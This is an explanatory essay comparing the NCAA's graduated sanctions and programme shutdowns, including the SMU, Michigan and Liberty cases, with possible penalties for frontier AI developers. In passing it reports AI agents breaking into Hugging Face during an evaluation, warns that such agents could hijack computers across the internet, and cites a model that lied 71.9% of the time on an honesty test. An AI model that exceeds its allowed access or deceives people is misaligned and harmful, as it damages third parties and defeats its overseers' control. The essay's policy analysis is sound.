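# The NCAA's graduated sanctions, and whether a "death penalty" for AI developers would deter

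## What is the NCAA's "death penalty", and what would be its equivalent for an AI developer?

The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) writes and enforces the rules for most college sport in the United States. It began in 1906 as a reform movement to protect college athletes, according to the NCAA's *Three Divisions. One Shared Purpose*. It now has about 1,100 member schools in three divisions, and more than 500,000 students compete for them. Schools in Division I, the top tier, generally have the most students and the largest sports budgets. When a team breaks the rules badly enough, or keeps breaking them, the NCAA can bar it from playing for a season or more. Journalists named this the "death penalty" in the 1980s, and the term is still used.

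No statute gives the NCAA this authority. The NCAA's constitution describes a "voluntary, self-governing organization" of colleges, universities and conferences (leagues of schools that play one another), and the members propose the rules and vote on them. Members also judge one another. NCAA staff investigate, and serious cases go to the Committee on Infractions, which is made up of volunteers from member schools and conferences and some members of the public with legal training. According to the NCAA's *Divisions I, II and III 2024-25 Infractions Annual Report* (2026), the vice-chair of the Division I committee was head of rules compliance at the University of Oklahoma, which is itself subject to the committee. The panels that hear individual cases exclude anyone with a conflict of interest. A voluntary body can stop a team from playing because a team needs opponents. In 1952, in its first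 formal enforcement action, the NCAA told its members not to play the University of Kentucky at basketball, which left Kentucky without a season.

In college sport, a programme is one university's team in one sport, with its staff and budget. Programmes cheat mainly to get better players. A school that secretly pays a talented teenager, or arranges for someone else to sit his entrance exam, gets a recruit who might have gone to a rival. Good recruits help a team win, and winning teams appear on national television and in lucrative end-of-season matches, which bring in money and attract the next year's recruits. The NCAA grades offences largely by the advantage gained. According to its *Understand how the infractions process works*, a Division I violation that brings a substantial recruiting or competitive advantage falls in Level I, the most serious, while an isolated violation that brings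 almost none falls in Level III. Recruiting was the largest category of violation in 2024–25, at 40%.

The rules on pay have loosened considerably, and each school may now share up to $21.5 million with its players. The temptation now is to exceed or evade that cap. Pells (2026), in *College watchdog eyeing possible NIL violations at between 5-10 Power Four schools*, reported that the College Sports Commission, a separate body that polices these payments, had questioned between five and ten schools in the most powerful conferences about possible spending over the cap and possible use of third-party payments to get around it. The questions did not necessarily mean a full investigation.

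### A scale with a shutdown at the top

Graduated sanctions are penalties that start small and rise with the seriousness or repetition of the offence. Most NCAA cases stay near the bottom of the scale. In 2024–25 the NCAA processed 3,329 minor violations across its three divisions, while the Division I Committee on Infractions issued 30 decisions. The NCAA's *Division I Proposal* of 2012, which the members adopted, allowed fines as low as $500 for minor offences. Heavier penalties include lost scholarships, limits on recruiting and exclusion from postseason tournaments. The death penalty appears in the proposal among the extra penalties for serious violations, as a "prohibition against specified competition in the sport during the regular season".

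The nickname is misleading because the university stays open and the ban covers only one sport. The NCAA's current manual for Division III, the tier without athletic scholarships, bans repeat violators for "one or two sports seasons" in the sport where the latest major violation took place. Expulsion from the NCAA would be much closer to a death sentence, and the 2012 Division I rules treat it as a separate measure, which the committee can only recommend. Still, the journalists had a point about severity. The football team at Southern Methodist University (SMU), which the NCAA closed for the 1987 season, did not have another winning season until 1997. A more accurate term is "shutdown penalty", meaning a sanction that stops the offender's main activity, temporarily or permanently. This term applies equally well outside sport.

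### What AI developers have promised

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. All four have made promises about how they will test, secure, release or hold back their models. The basis for such promises can vary widely, and it determines who, if anyone, can punish a breach.

Companies write their own voluntary safety policies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives an example. In August 2025 xAI published a policy under which it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding, so the company that wrote the rule also judged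 whether it had broken it. Gallagher, whose organisation tracks broken and altered safety policies, thinks xAI's explanation gets the risk backwards, since a model that acts on its own may be more dangerous when dishonest.

A legal duty adds an outside enforcer. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that ignores its framework can face a fine. But the company still writes the framework. According to Gallagher, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document to satisfy it and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A developer can therefore partly decide which of its promises the state may enforce.

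A compute commitment limits or discloses the computing power that a company uses to train or run its models. It can be voluntary or compulsory. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a strict version. During a temporary pause on improving frontier models, the government could require companies to spend all their computing power on inference, which means running existing models rather than building better ones. No developer is under such a rule, but there is a milder, voluntary example. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes an announcement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. The delay postpones a training run without capping its size. Compute appeals to enforcers because an inspector with access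 to a data centre can count chips and measure electricity, whereas whether a model is "safe enough" is a matter of opinion.

The inference rule also suggests what a death penalty for an AI developer might look like. The NCAA cancels a team's games but lets the university keep operating. The nearest equivalent would be an order to stop training new frontier models for a fixed period while the company continues to serve the models it has already released. Withdrawing the released models too would be harsher, because it would affect customers the same day. How well the analogy fits depends on the company. Google could lose a year of training and still have its search and advertising businesses, much as a university that loses football still has its other teams and its classes, but OpenAI and Anthropic have far less other business to rely on.

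Developers have already paused training briefly by choice. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A pause is therefore technically possible, but a company that pauses voluntarily can decide when to resume, which it could not do under a penalty.

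### Too small to matter, too destructive to use

A penalty won't deter a rational offender if it costs less than the offence brings in. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. When Gallagher wrote in 2026, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every half hour. College sport has had the same problem on a smaller scale. Fines for serious Division I violations used to start at $5,000, until the Division I council raised the minimum to between $25,000 and $50,000, as reported in Athletic Business' *NCAA D-I Council Adopts Changes to Infractions Penalties*. The committee can add a percentage of the programme's budget. Even so, $50,000 is a small sum to a school that may share $21.5 million with its players.

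Another weakness of a very large penalty is that the enforcer may not dare to use it. Offenders are less likely to believe a threat if carrying it out would hurt many people who did nothing wrong. In sport, a ban does considerable harm to players who never took a payment and to opponents who lose a fixture. The NCAA has not closed a Division I programme since SMU. That could be because the example frightened everybody into behaving, which would be a reason to copy the penalty, or because the NCAA became too afraid to use it again, which would be a reason not to.

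Banning an AI developer would also harm customers who depend on its models and staff who had no part in the breach. It might even defeat the rule's purpose, if a less careful rival moved ahead in the meantime. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a developer banned for the length of one football season could lose its place at the front. The comparison with sport is slightly weaker here, because every team starts a new season with no wins and no losses, while a developer returning from a ban would start behind. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's view that a pause by a single lab would only change who leads the field, and that a credible slowdown needs several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop together and check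 on one another. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, but it is a serious one, and every developer's lawyers would raise it with a regulator considering a shutdown.

The question is whether any penalty is large enough to change a frontier developer's behaviour and still practical enough to use that the developer expects to face it. The NCAA has spent decades looking for such a penalty for universities, so its record is worth studying.

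### Where the two settings differ

The NCAA's record needs to be applied carefully to AI developers, because there are few of them. The NCAA oversees hundreds of schools in Division I alone, so if it closes one programme, the others still have plenty of opponents. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose count Gallagher cites. Stopping one of them would remove a noticeable part of the industry and hand its customers to a few rivals. Punishment would also be harder to predict. Universities can get a fair idea of the punishment for a given offence from thirty decisions a year, but a regulator of a dozen companies might go years without two similar cases.

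AI developers also don't belong to anything like the NCAA. No association writes common rules for them, hears cases and imposes penalties that they have agreed in advance to accept. An association would also lack the NCAA's main source of power, since a developer does not need its competitors' cooperation to train a model. It needs chips, electricity and customers, and governments and suppliers hold the power to cut those off. The industry has begun to ask for firmer controls. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety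 commitments. He also wrote that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a later essay, outlines legislation with audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. Such evaluators would do part of the work of the NCAA's investigators, but without a Committee on Infractions to report to.

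The most serious difference is in the harm that violations can cause. When a college team wins with an ineligible player, the NCAA can strike the win from the records and take back the trophy. The losing side never gets its season back, but the damage stays within sport. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He heads one of the companies concerned, and his forecast may well be wrong. If it is even roughly right, a penalty imposed afterwards could not repair the damage, and no developer could pay for it. An enforcer would have to punish a skipped test or an undisclosed training run before any harm occurs, when a severe penalty is hardest to justify.

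## How does the NCAA match penalties to violations?

The NCAA can punish a school for a violation that gained it nothing. Its definitions of serious violations cover conduct "intended to provide" an advantage as well as conduct that provided one. In November 2026 it punished Liberty University over text messages to two football players at another school, neither of whom joined Liberty. The size of a punishment comes from a grid of levels and classes, which the Committee on Infractions adjusts for cooperation and earlier offences.

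### From a tip to an appeal

Schools must promptly report their own violations to the NCAA, and most violations come to light this way. A specialist team processes the thousands of minor ones reported each year. Other cases begin with a tip from a rival, a member of the public or a confidential source. According to the NCAA's overview of enforcement (2024), staff open a case if they receive credible, specific information about a possible violation. If they need to investigate, they send the school a notice of inquiry.

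NCAA investigators cannot issue subpoenas, so the member schools have written a duty to cooperate into their rules. Coaches and other staff must preserve records as soon as they hear of a possible violation, hand over phones and accounts, and answer questions truthfully. They must also encourage their lawyers, agents and spouses to cooperate. If someone refuses, investigators can charge the refusal as a separate violation, and the committee may treat it as support for the original charge. The committee can also impose immediate penalties that last until the refusal ends.

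When the evidence holds up, the staff set out formal charges in a notice of allegations. The NCAA's *Division I Enforcement Charging Guidelines* explain what they consider before accusing a school of failing to cooperate, failing to monitor its staff or lacking control of its sports department. What happens next depends on how much the parties agree about:

- In a negotiated resolution, they agree on everything, including the penalties. A panel of the committee reviews the deal, and nobody can appeal.
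- In a summary disposition, they agree on the facts and the seriousness of the violations, and the panel decides the penalties.
- In a written-record hearing, the panel settles limited disagreements on paper.
- In a full hearing, which the NCAA reserves for a small set of cases, the parties argue in front of the panel.

People in the same case can take different routes, so one coach may settle while the university fights on.

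Appeals go to a separate Infractions Appeals Committee and are hard to win. Under rules in force since January 2023, which the NCAA (2021) summarised in advance, the committee must uphold a finding that has some support in the record unless no reasonable person could have reached it. A school also cannot appeal a core penalty (one of the standard penalties in the grid) just because it is harsh. To change a core penalty within the published range, the school has to overturn the finding or classification behind it. An appeal no longer suspends the penalties automatically, but a party can still insist on a suspension.

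### Levels and classes

Level I covers violations that bring, or are meant to bring, a substantial advantage, and anything that seriously threatens the integrity of college sport. Cash payments to recruits and lying to investigators can both qualify. Level II covers violations that bring a more than minimal but less than substantial advantage. Improper contact with another school's player is a typical example. Level III covers isolated or inadvertent violations, though a long run of them may count together as Level II.

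Within Levels I and II, a panel classifies each party's case separately as aggravated, standard or mitigated. It weighs aggravating factors, such as careful planning, obstruction or a pattern of earlier breaches, against mitigating factors, such as a prompt admission, considering both their number and importance. In the 2025 Michigan football case, the panel put the university at Level I-Aggravated, its head coach at the time of the decision at Level II-Standard and a former assistant at Level II-Mitigated.

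A school earns one of the mitigating factors by reporting an average of at least five minor (Level III) violations a year. Michigan had reported 92 between 2019 and 2024 and got the credit, even though its compliance office had failed to detect a cheating scheme that ran across three seasons. Reporting many minor violations therefore seems to be weak evidence that a school is following the important rules.

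Cooperation can earn a much larger reward. In June 2024 the members defined "exemplary cooperation", which Durham Wright describes in *Division I Council adopts changes to infractions penalties*. A school can qualify, for example, by naming witnesses the investigators did not know about, pointing out further violations, or spending heavily to gather evidence quickly. The panel then lowers the case by one class, such as from Level I-Standard to Level I-Mitigated. It also drops any ban from postseason tournaments, unless the school is a repeat violator.

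The NCAA is giving up one of its most painful penalties in return for information that it cannot compel anyone to provide. That may be a good trade, because an enforcer with weak investigative powers will catch few offenders by itself, and a harsh penalty is not much use against a violation that nobody discovers. A regulator of AI developers would have a similar problem, since much of the evidence of a skipped safety test would be on the developer's own computers.

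### What each penalty takes from the offender

The grid in Figure 19-1 of the Division I manual sets a range of core penalties for each class, and a panel must justify any penalty outside that range.

Fines go into a fund for athletes in financial need. For Level I and II violations, the fixed part of the fine starts at $25,000 to $50,000, depending on the class, and the panel can add up to 10% of the programme's budget. Scholarship cuts reduce the number of players a team can pay for, which can weaken it for years. Recruiting limits make it harder to sign future players by reducing the number of visits a school may host or by stopping its coaches from contacting recruits for a few weeks.

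A postseason ban takes away income, television exposure and, for some players, their only chance at a title. It can last up to five years. The rules allow it only in Level I cases and require it in Level I-Aggravated cases. Panels can also vacate results, striking a team's wins from the records, usually because an ineligible athlete played. Vacating results is formally optional, but panels do it so often that it is almost a core penalty in practice.

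Probation has the least immediate effect. A school on probation plays as normal but must file yearly compliance reports, tell recruits in writing about its violations and put a prominent link to the decision on its athletics website. The main threat is that further violations during probation can bring heavier penalties.

A show-cause order penalizes an individual, such as a coach. While it lasts, any NCAA school that employs the coach must apply the order's restrictions or persuade the committee that they should not apply. The restrictions range from attending a rules seminar at the coach's own expense to a ban on all athletics work, and very few schools would hire a coach under such a ban. The order prevents a coach from escaping the consequences by moving to another NCAA school, but it doesn't bind professional teams.

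Fines rise steeply with the seriousness of the violation. Under the NCAA's *Standard Penalties for Level III Violations in Division I*, a school that fields an ineligible athlete pays $500 for each contest and $500 for each athlete, up to $5,000 per incident. The table adds four cases that are more serious: the case in the NCAA's *Tampering violations occurred in North Dakota football program*, the NCAA's decision on Virginia Tech cross country, its settlement with a school that had used ineligible players in at least a dozen sports, and the Michigan case.

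| Class | Case | Fine | Probation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level II-Mitigated | North Dakota, football | $25,000 | 1 year |
| Level II-Standard | Virginia Tech, cross country | $30,000 plus 1% of the programme's budget | 1 year |
| Level I-Mitigated | Ineligible players in many sports | $30,000 plus 3% of the four largest budgets involved | 3 years |
| Level I-Aggravated | Michigan, football | $50,000 plus 10% of the football budget, plus sums in place of other penalties | 4 years |

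The fixed part of the fine only doubles between the top row and the bottom, so nearly all the difference comes from the percentage. The percentage also makes the fine larger for larger offenders, while a flat limit, such as the one in California's SB 53, is the same for offenders of any size.

### How the shutdown stopped being the expected penalty

In 1985 the members adopted a rule that pushed the committee towards closing the teams of repeat offenders. The NCAA's *Enforcement Process* describes the rule as it stood when violations were either "major" or "secondary". It applied if a school committed a major violation after the NCAA had announced an earlier major case against it, and within five years of the start of that case's penalty. The two cases did not have to involve the same sport, so a school already penalized over basketball could lose its football team.

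The committee could then bar the team involved in the latest case from some or all outside competition for one or two seasons, and bar its coaches from coaching at the school during that time. It could also ban new scholarships and all recruiting in the sport for two years. The university could lose its vote in the NCAA and its places on NCAA committees for four years.

The committee could make exceptions, but only for "specifically stated reasons". Having to justify leniency in writing makes a committee more likely to carry out its threat, which strengthens deterrence. But the rule was looser than its nickname suggests, because the penalties "may include any" of those on the list, so the committee could cut scholarships and let the team keep playing.

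Outside that rule, schools had little idea what penalties to expect. The committee set them case by case, and the NCAA thought precedent difficult or even impossible to apply because no two cases were alike. The system of levels and ranges that took effect in 2013 was meant to make penalties more predictable. Education Week (2012) quoted one of the reformers as wanting to remove the "risk-reward" analysis that tempted people to cheat. The committee was to grow from 10 members to as many as 24 so that smaller panels could decide cases faster. Head coaches would also share the blame for violations by assistants they had failed to supervise.

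The same reforms abolished the repeat-violator rule. The committee could still ban a team from playing, but it no longer had to give reasons for choosing a milder penalty. This made a shutdown less predictable, even though the reforms made penalties in general more predictable.

Later changes raised the maximums for nearly everything else. After basketball reforms in 2018, the maximum postseason ban rose to five years and the maximum show-cause order to a lifetime, according to the NCAA's *Changes to the Division I Infractions Process* (2019). Panels could also take away a school's share of postseason revenue. In January 2023, the members restored a weaker version of the repeat-violator rule. It allows but does not require a panel to exceed the normal penalty range when a school offends again within five years. Individuals remain repeat violators for life.

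In 2024 the NCAA raised its minimum fines and increased the share of a programme's budget added to them from 1% to as much as 10%. Baylor's football case, classed as Level II-Standard, had brought the old minimum fine of $5,000 and four years of probation, according to Baylor University's *NCAA Decision*. In the NCAA's *Division I Council approves changes to infractions penalties*, Geoffrey Mearns, the university president who chaired the committee behind the proposal, described larger fines as a meaningful deterrent that would not penalise athletes.

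The NCAA's older guidance described some harm to innocent players as an unavoidable result of punishing their schools. Under its current constitution, the divisions must avoid such harm "to the greatest extent possible", and that requirement decided the most important part of the Michigan case.

### Michigan football, 2025

College football coaches often send in plays by hand signals. NCAA rules let teams decode an opponent's signals during a game, but not send people to scout a future opponent's games in person. According to the NCAA's *University of Michigan Public Infractions Decision* (2025), Connor Stalions, a Michigan staff member, organised such scouting from 2021 to 2023. He bought tickets for other people, who filmed the signallers on the sidelines and sent him the footage. The NCAA panel counted 56 instances of this scouting at 52 games, involving 13 future opponents.

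The NCAA received information from a confidential source on 17 October 2023 and alerted Michigan the next day. Several people then obstructed the investigation. Stalions destroyed his phone and a hard drive. Jim Harbaugh, the head coach at the time, refused to give an interview or produce records. Sherrone Moore, an assistant who later succeeded him, deleted more than 50 text messages. The panel heard the case in June 2025 and published its decision in August, 22 months after the tip.

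Michigan was also a repeat violator, because the NCAA had punished its football programme in 2024 for breaking recruiting rules. The university objected that it had not reoffended after a punishment, since the scouting took place before the earlier case was over. The panel replied that the five-year window runs in both directions from the start of a penalty, and that Michigan's reading would encourage schools to hide violations or manipulate the timing of their cases. The committee's procedures list six circumstances that may justify penalties above the normal range. The panel found all six but kept the university's penalties within the range.

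The grid required a postseason ban at Level I-Aggravated, and the panel wrote that a ban of several years "would be appropriate". But it imposed none, reasoning that a ban would punish current players for the actions of coaches and staff who had left. Scholarship cuts were also compulsory but no longer made much sense. On the evening of the hearing's first day, a judge had approved a legal settlement that replaced limits on scholarships with limits on squad size, and NCAA members had not yet decided whether to make squad cuts the penalty instead. The panel therefore replaced both penalties with fines.

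Michigan had to pay $50,000, 10% of its football budget, 10% of the cost of its football scholarships for a year, and a sum equal to two seasons of postseason revenue. The total could reach $35 million, including about $27 million for the postseason revenue and $7.2 million for the share of the budget, according to Yahoo Sports estimates cited in On3's *NCAA reveals why vacating Michigan wins, national championship were not considered*. The previous record was Tennessee's $8 million in 2023, Front Office Sports reported. The $50,000, which NCAA members had raised tenfold from the old minimum, is about 0.14% of that $35 million.

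The $27 million in fines that the panel imposed instead of a two-year postseason ban is probably not an equal penalty. The university pays the fines, while the team can still play for a championship and promise recruits the same chance. Michigan's athletic director, Warde Manuel, said he was relieved that the team had kept its postseason opportunities, even as the university prepared to appeal the fines. It later dropped the appeal, according to Eleven Warriors' *Michigan, Sherrone Moore Withdraw NCAA Appeals for Sign-Stealing Punishments* (2025). Manuel's relief suggests that Michigan feared a ban more than any other penalty.

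The panel's reasoning also has a gap, because although most of the offenders had left, Moore was still at Michigan as head coach. His offence was deleting messages, not scouting, and the panel punished him separately with a two-year show-cause order and a one-game suspension, on top of the two games Michigan had already imposed.

The people who had left Michigan received the longest personal penalties. Stalions got an eight-year show-cause order, which the appeals committee upheld in February 2026, according to National Football Post's *NCAA denies Connor Stalions' appeal of Michigan sign-stealing penalty*. Harbaugh got a ten-year order that begins in August 2028, when an earlier four-year order expires, and lasts until 2038. He had already moved to professional football, where the orders don't apply.

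Michigan kept its wins and its national championship. Kay Norton, who chaired the committee, said there was too little evidence that the scheme had affected the outcome of games, partly because the NCAA had acted quickly. The panel also wrote that nobody would ever know how much the scheme had helped, because people had destroyed or withheld the evidence. Stalions received a longer show-cause order for that, but the missing evidence may well have protected the team.

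The panel did not discuss closing the football programme in its reasoning on penalties. This was the university's fifth serious case and its second in football in two years, and it involved a two-year scheme and destroyed evidence. If a panel doesn't consider a shutdown in such a case, other schools have little reason to expect one. The panel did say that the penalty guidelines no longer suited college sport, and it asked the members to revise them. The NCAA (2026) has since assigned a task force to evaluate the infractions process.

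### Liberty football, 2026

Most cases are much smaller. A college player who wants to change schools enters the transfer portal, a database where other coaches can see that he is available. Contacting him before he enters it is called tampering. *Tampering violations occurred in Liberty football program* (Durham Wright, 2026) reports that two assistant coaches at Liberty and its director of player personnel contacted two players who were not yet in the portal. They sent 89 text messages and made six phone calls to the players and their representatives, according to *Liberty punished for tampering violations as Ole Miss awaits NCAA decision* (Hodges, 2026).

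In August, Liberty imposed penalties on itself to try to settle its case, which involved Level II violations, according to Graham (2026), in *Liberty suspends three football staff members to try to resolve NCAA case*. The three staff members had served their suspensions, of one or two games each, more than two months before the NCAA announced its decision.

The university paid $25,000 and went on probation for a year. It also accepted a three-week ban on contacting recruits, another on hosting unofficial visits, and small cuts in official visits and in the time its staff could spend recruiting. The three men received show-cause orders of one or two years, which forbid them to contact potential transfers during the January 2027 transfer window. Jamey Chadwell, the head coach, had not known about the messages but still lost a week of contact with recruits, because head coaches have been automatically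 responsible for their staff's serious violations since 2023.

North Dakota also paid $25,000 for tampering that year, and the Highland County Press reported the same fine for Iowa. Iowa's player did join the team, and Iowa had to vacate the results of the games he played while ineligible, but its fine was no higher than Liberty's. A rich programme can therefore estimate fairly well what an early approach to another school's player will cost, and may decide that a good player is worth it. The limits on staff are harder to dismiss, since they stop the people who broke the rule from recruiting at the busiest time of year.

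The NCAA had promised tougher penalties, as the title of Sports Law Expert's *Colleges and Universities Face ‘Significant Penalties’ as NCAA Focuses on Transfer Process* (2026) indicates, and it has adopted them for one type of offence. In April 2026, Division I set a fixed penalty for schools that take a transferring player who never entered the portal (NCAA, 2026). The head coach loses all coaching, recruiting and administrative duties for half a season, and the school pays 20% of the sport's budget, twice the maximum percentage in the grid. For a football programme with Michigan's budget, the fine would be about $14 million for a single player.

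## How often has the NCAA shut a programme down, and what followed?

In more than seventy years of formal enforcement, the NCAA has shut down five teams. Three played at the top level of college sport, and two were small teams in lower divisions. Only SMU's football team lost a season under the repeat-violator rule of 1985.

| Team | Level | Seasons banned | Earlier major case | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
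| Kentucky, men's basketball | Top level | 1952–53 | None | Unbeaten in its first season back |
| Southwestern Louisiana, men's basketball | Division I | 1973–74 and 1974–75 | 1968 | Resumed under a new coach |
| SMU, football | Division I | 1987 | 1985 and several before | No winning season until 1997 |
| Morehouse, men's soccer | Division II | 2004 and 2005 | None | Became an informal campus sport |
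| MacMurray, men's tennis | Division III | 2005–06 and 2006–07 | None | Never returned |

### Kentucky and Southwestern Louisiana

Kentucky's ban followed a gambling scandal. In October 1951, police arrested three former Kentucky players for taking bribes to keep the score close in a 1949 tournament game, a practice called point shaving. The NCAA then examined the whole basketball programme and found that ten players had received improper financial aid, and that the coach, Adolph Rupp, had knowingly played them while they were ineligible.

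Kentucky's own conference had already excluded it from league games when the NCAA imposed its ban in October 1952. Formally, the ban was a boycott by the other members, based on a clause in the NCAA's constitution that required them to play only schools that followed the rules. The damage did not last, as Rupp kept his job and Kentucky won all 25 of its games in the season after the ban.

The University of Southwestern Louisiana, now the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, had already served two years of probation from January 1968. The NCAA's interim report from early 1973, *University of Southwestern Louisiana, Lafayette, Louisiana*, describes basketball coaches who lent players their cars, let them buy petrol on university credit cards and gave visiting recruits $15 or $20 for entertainment. Most of these violations were petty, but the committee took a much graver view of the academic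 fraud, in which an assistant coach had altered a recruit's school transcript and forged the principal's signature. It also noted that the head coach, the assistant and the athletic director had all been involved in the 1968 case. The university had put the three men on indefinite probation and stopped the coaches from recruiting for two years, but it had not dismissed anyone.

The NCAA alleged about 125 violations. It barred the University of Southwestern Louisiana's basketball team from the 1973–74 and 1974–75 seasons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *University of Southwestern Louisiana basketball, 1973-75*, and took away the university's vote for four years. The NCAA's council recommended expulsion, but the members did not expel the university. No other Division I team has been banned for two full seasons.

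Some of the people involved thought the NCAA had singled them out. The head coach, Beryl Shipley, had begun recruiting Black players in 1966, when the local colleges had an unwritten rule against it. The state would not fund the players' scholarships, so he raised the money from Lafayette's Black residents, and the NCAA put the university on probation over how the players received it. One of those players, Elvin Ivory, later said that not everyone welcomed a winning team with Black players. Forging a transcript is a serious offence whatever the motives of the people who reported it, but when an enforcer closes only one team in a generation, that team's supporters are likely to ask why it chose theirs.

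### How SMU came to be a repeat offender

SMU is a private university in Dallas. In 1986 it had just over 9,000 students, which made it the second-smallest school in the Southwest Conference, a league of eight Texas schools and the University of Arkansas. Its football team had only nine winning seasons between 1951 and 1979. In the 1970s its coaches began paying recruits, at first $20 or $50 at a time. Boosters, wealthy supporters who help fund college teams, later supplied much larger sums. The team won 52 of its 72 games from 1980 to 1986 and went unbeaten in 1982.

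The NCAA's lighter penalties did little to stop this. In 1981 the NCAA put the team on probation and barred it from television and from bowl games, the lucrative matches at the end of the football season. SMU still won its conference championship that year. The next case began with Sean Stopperich, a lineman from Pittsburgh who had promised to play for his local university before SMU recruited him. He and his family told the NCAA they had received $11,020 in cash in 1984, according to a source quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pittsburgh Prep Star’s Story Led to SMU Penalties*.

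In August 1985 the NCAA found 36 violations and put SMU on probation for three years. The team lost bowl and television appearances for two years, all 30 of its new scholarships for 1986 and 15 for 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SMU Banned From Playing Football in ’87* (1987). The university had to cut ties with nine boosters. It threatened to sue.

SMU knew that another violation could get its programme shut down. Two months before the ruling, NCAA members had passed the repeat-violator rule by 427 votes to 6, and SMU was one of the six, according to Sports Illustrated's *Shame on You, SMU* (1987). Yet a booster was paying players again within a month of the ruling, in amounts from $50 to $725.

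SMU kept paying players because it had already promised them the money. The NCAA's report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, found that "key athletic department staff members" had agreed to honour promises made to players before the 1984–85 school year, and to make no new ones. In fact, the university's board of governors had made the decision. Under its chairman, Bill Clements, the board had secretly adopted a plan to keep paying those players until they graduated. Clements, a former governor of Texas, was elected governor again in November 1986.

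The board kept paying players partly out of a sense of obligation and partly because a player whose money stopped might go to the NCAA. Any threat against repeat offenders has this weakness, because an organisation that has hidden one violation may expose it by starting to obey the rules, so continuing to break them may seem safer. An AI developer that had concealed a failed safety test could face the same problem.

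David Stanley, a former linebacker whom SMU had dropped from the team, exposed the university by telling the Dallas television station WFAA about payments he had received. WFAA broadcast his account in a 40-minute report in November 1986 (Sports Illustrated, 1986). The station had an envelope, postmarked October 1985, that SMU's recruiting coordinator had apparently addressed to Stanley's mother. The date put the payments after the start of SMU's probation, which made the university liable for a shutdown. The NCAA had not uncovered the payments while supervising SMU's probation.

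### The 1987 ruling

SMU then cooperated about as fully as a university could. According to the SMU Daily Campus, Lonnie Kliever, a professor of religious studies, investigated alongside the NCAA and, 19 days before the ruling, sent it a report confirming the payments. David Berst, the NCAA's head of enforcement, said the NCAA could not have proved the payments without SMU's evidence. The two men had promised witnesses immunity and confidentiality, so the committee learned what had happened but not who had done it. One committee member complained that he had no individuals to punish.

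The university's interim president, William Stallcup, asked for the university to impose its own "severe sanctions" and promised not to appeal, as the Los Angeles Times' *SMU Tries to Avoid ‘Death Penalty’* reported. He proposed dropping two games from each of the next two seasons and cutting some coaches and scholarships. The NCAA's enforcement staff wanted an only slightly harsher penalty, a two-season ban on games outside the conference.

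On 25 February 1987 the committee went much further and barred SMU from playing any games that year, according to the NCAA's case summary, *Southern Methodist University* (1987). Players could do only fitness training in 1987. In 1988 SMU could play only seven conference games, all at opponents' stadiums, which protected the opponents' ticket income. Recruits could not visit at the university's expense until the 1988–89 school year, and the university had to accept annual audits.

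Later accounts disagree about several details of the case:

- **The number of players.** The NCAA summary gives 21 players and about $61,000, while many accounts give 13 players and the same sum. The Los Angeles Times' *SMU Is Banned From Football For One Season* supplies the explanation. Thirteen players shared $47,000 in 1985–86, and eight shared about $14,000 in the autumn of 1986. The eight were among the original thirteen, so the total of 21 counts them twice. The $61,000 covers only the payments made after the 1985 ruling, and SMU had been paying players for years before that.
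- **The number of scholarships.** SMU could award no new football scholarships for 1987–88 and 15 for 1988–89. The normal limit was 25 a year, so the ruling removed 35 at most. A commonly quoted total of 55 covers four years and probably includes cuts from the 1985 case.
- **The name of the penalty.** *NCAA suspends SMU football program for 1987 season* (2021) treats the ruling as stopping short of the death penalty, while the Gainesville Times' *'Death' from above* calls it the only one in football. The rule allowed a ban of one or two seasons, and the NCAA's summary labels SMU a "repeat violator", so this was a shutdown under the rule, though a shorter one than the maximum. Meyers (2022) describes a two-year ban, but the NCAA imposed only the first year.

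SMU cancelled the second year itself. *Mustangs may be crippled for years to come* (Hail, 1987) reported in May that the university would sit out 1988. One reason was fear for the safety of the few undersized players who remained, according to *SMU's death penalty* (Fortune, 2013).

### What the ban did to SMU

So few players remained because the NCAA, to spare the innocent, had allowed all of them to transfer and play elsewhere immediately. Recruiters were queueing outside the football office by eight o'clock on the morning after the announcement. More than 180 coaches had come by the end of the next day, Sports Illustrated reported, and some appeared to be breaking NCAA recruiting rules. John Stollenwerck, a reserve quarterback, said of the boosters, "They were trying to buy us a better program. They bought us no program." He said he had taken no money, and he was the third generation of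 his family to play quarterback at SMU.

SMU therefore lost two seasons and nearly all its players to a one-season ban. If an AI developer had to halt training, rivals could likewise hire away its researchers, who would not come back when the halt ended.

Frank Remington, the law professor who chaired the committee, predicted that SMU would need five or six years to rebuild, but it took much longer. The team had its first winning season in 1997 and its first bowl game in 2009, and it joined a major conference, the Atlantic Coast Conference, only in 2024. It won about 36% of its regular-season games over its first 33 seasons back.

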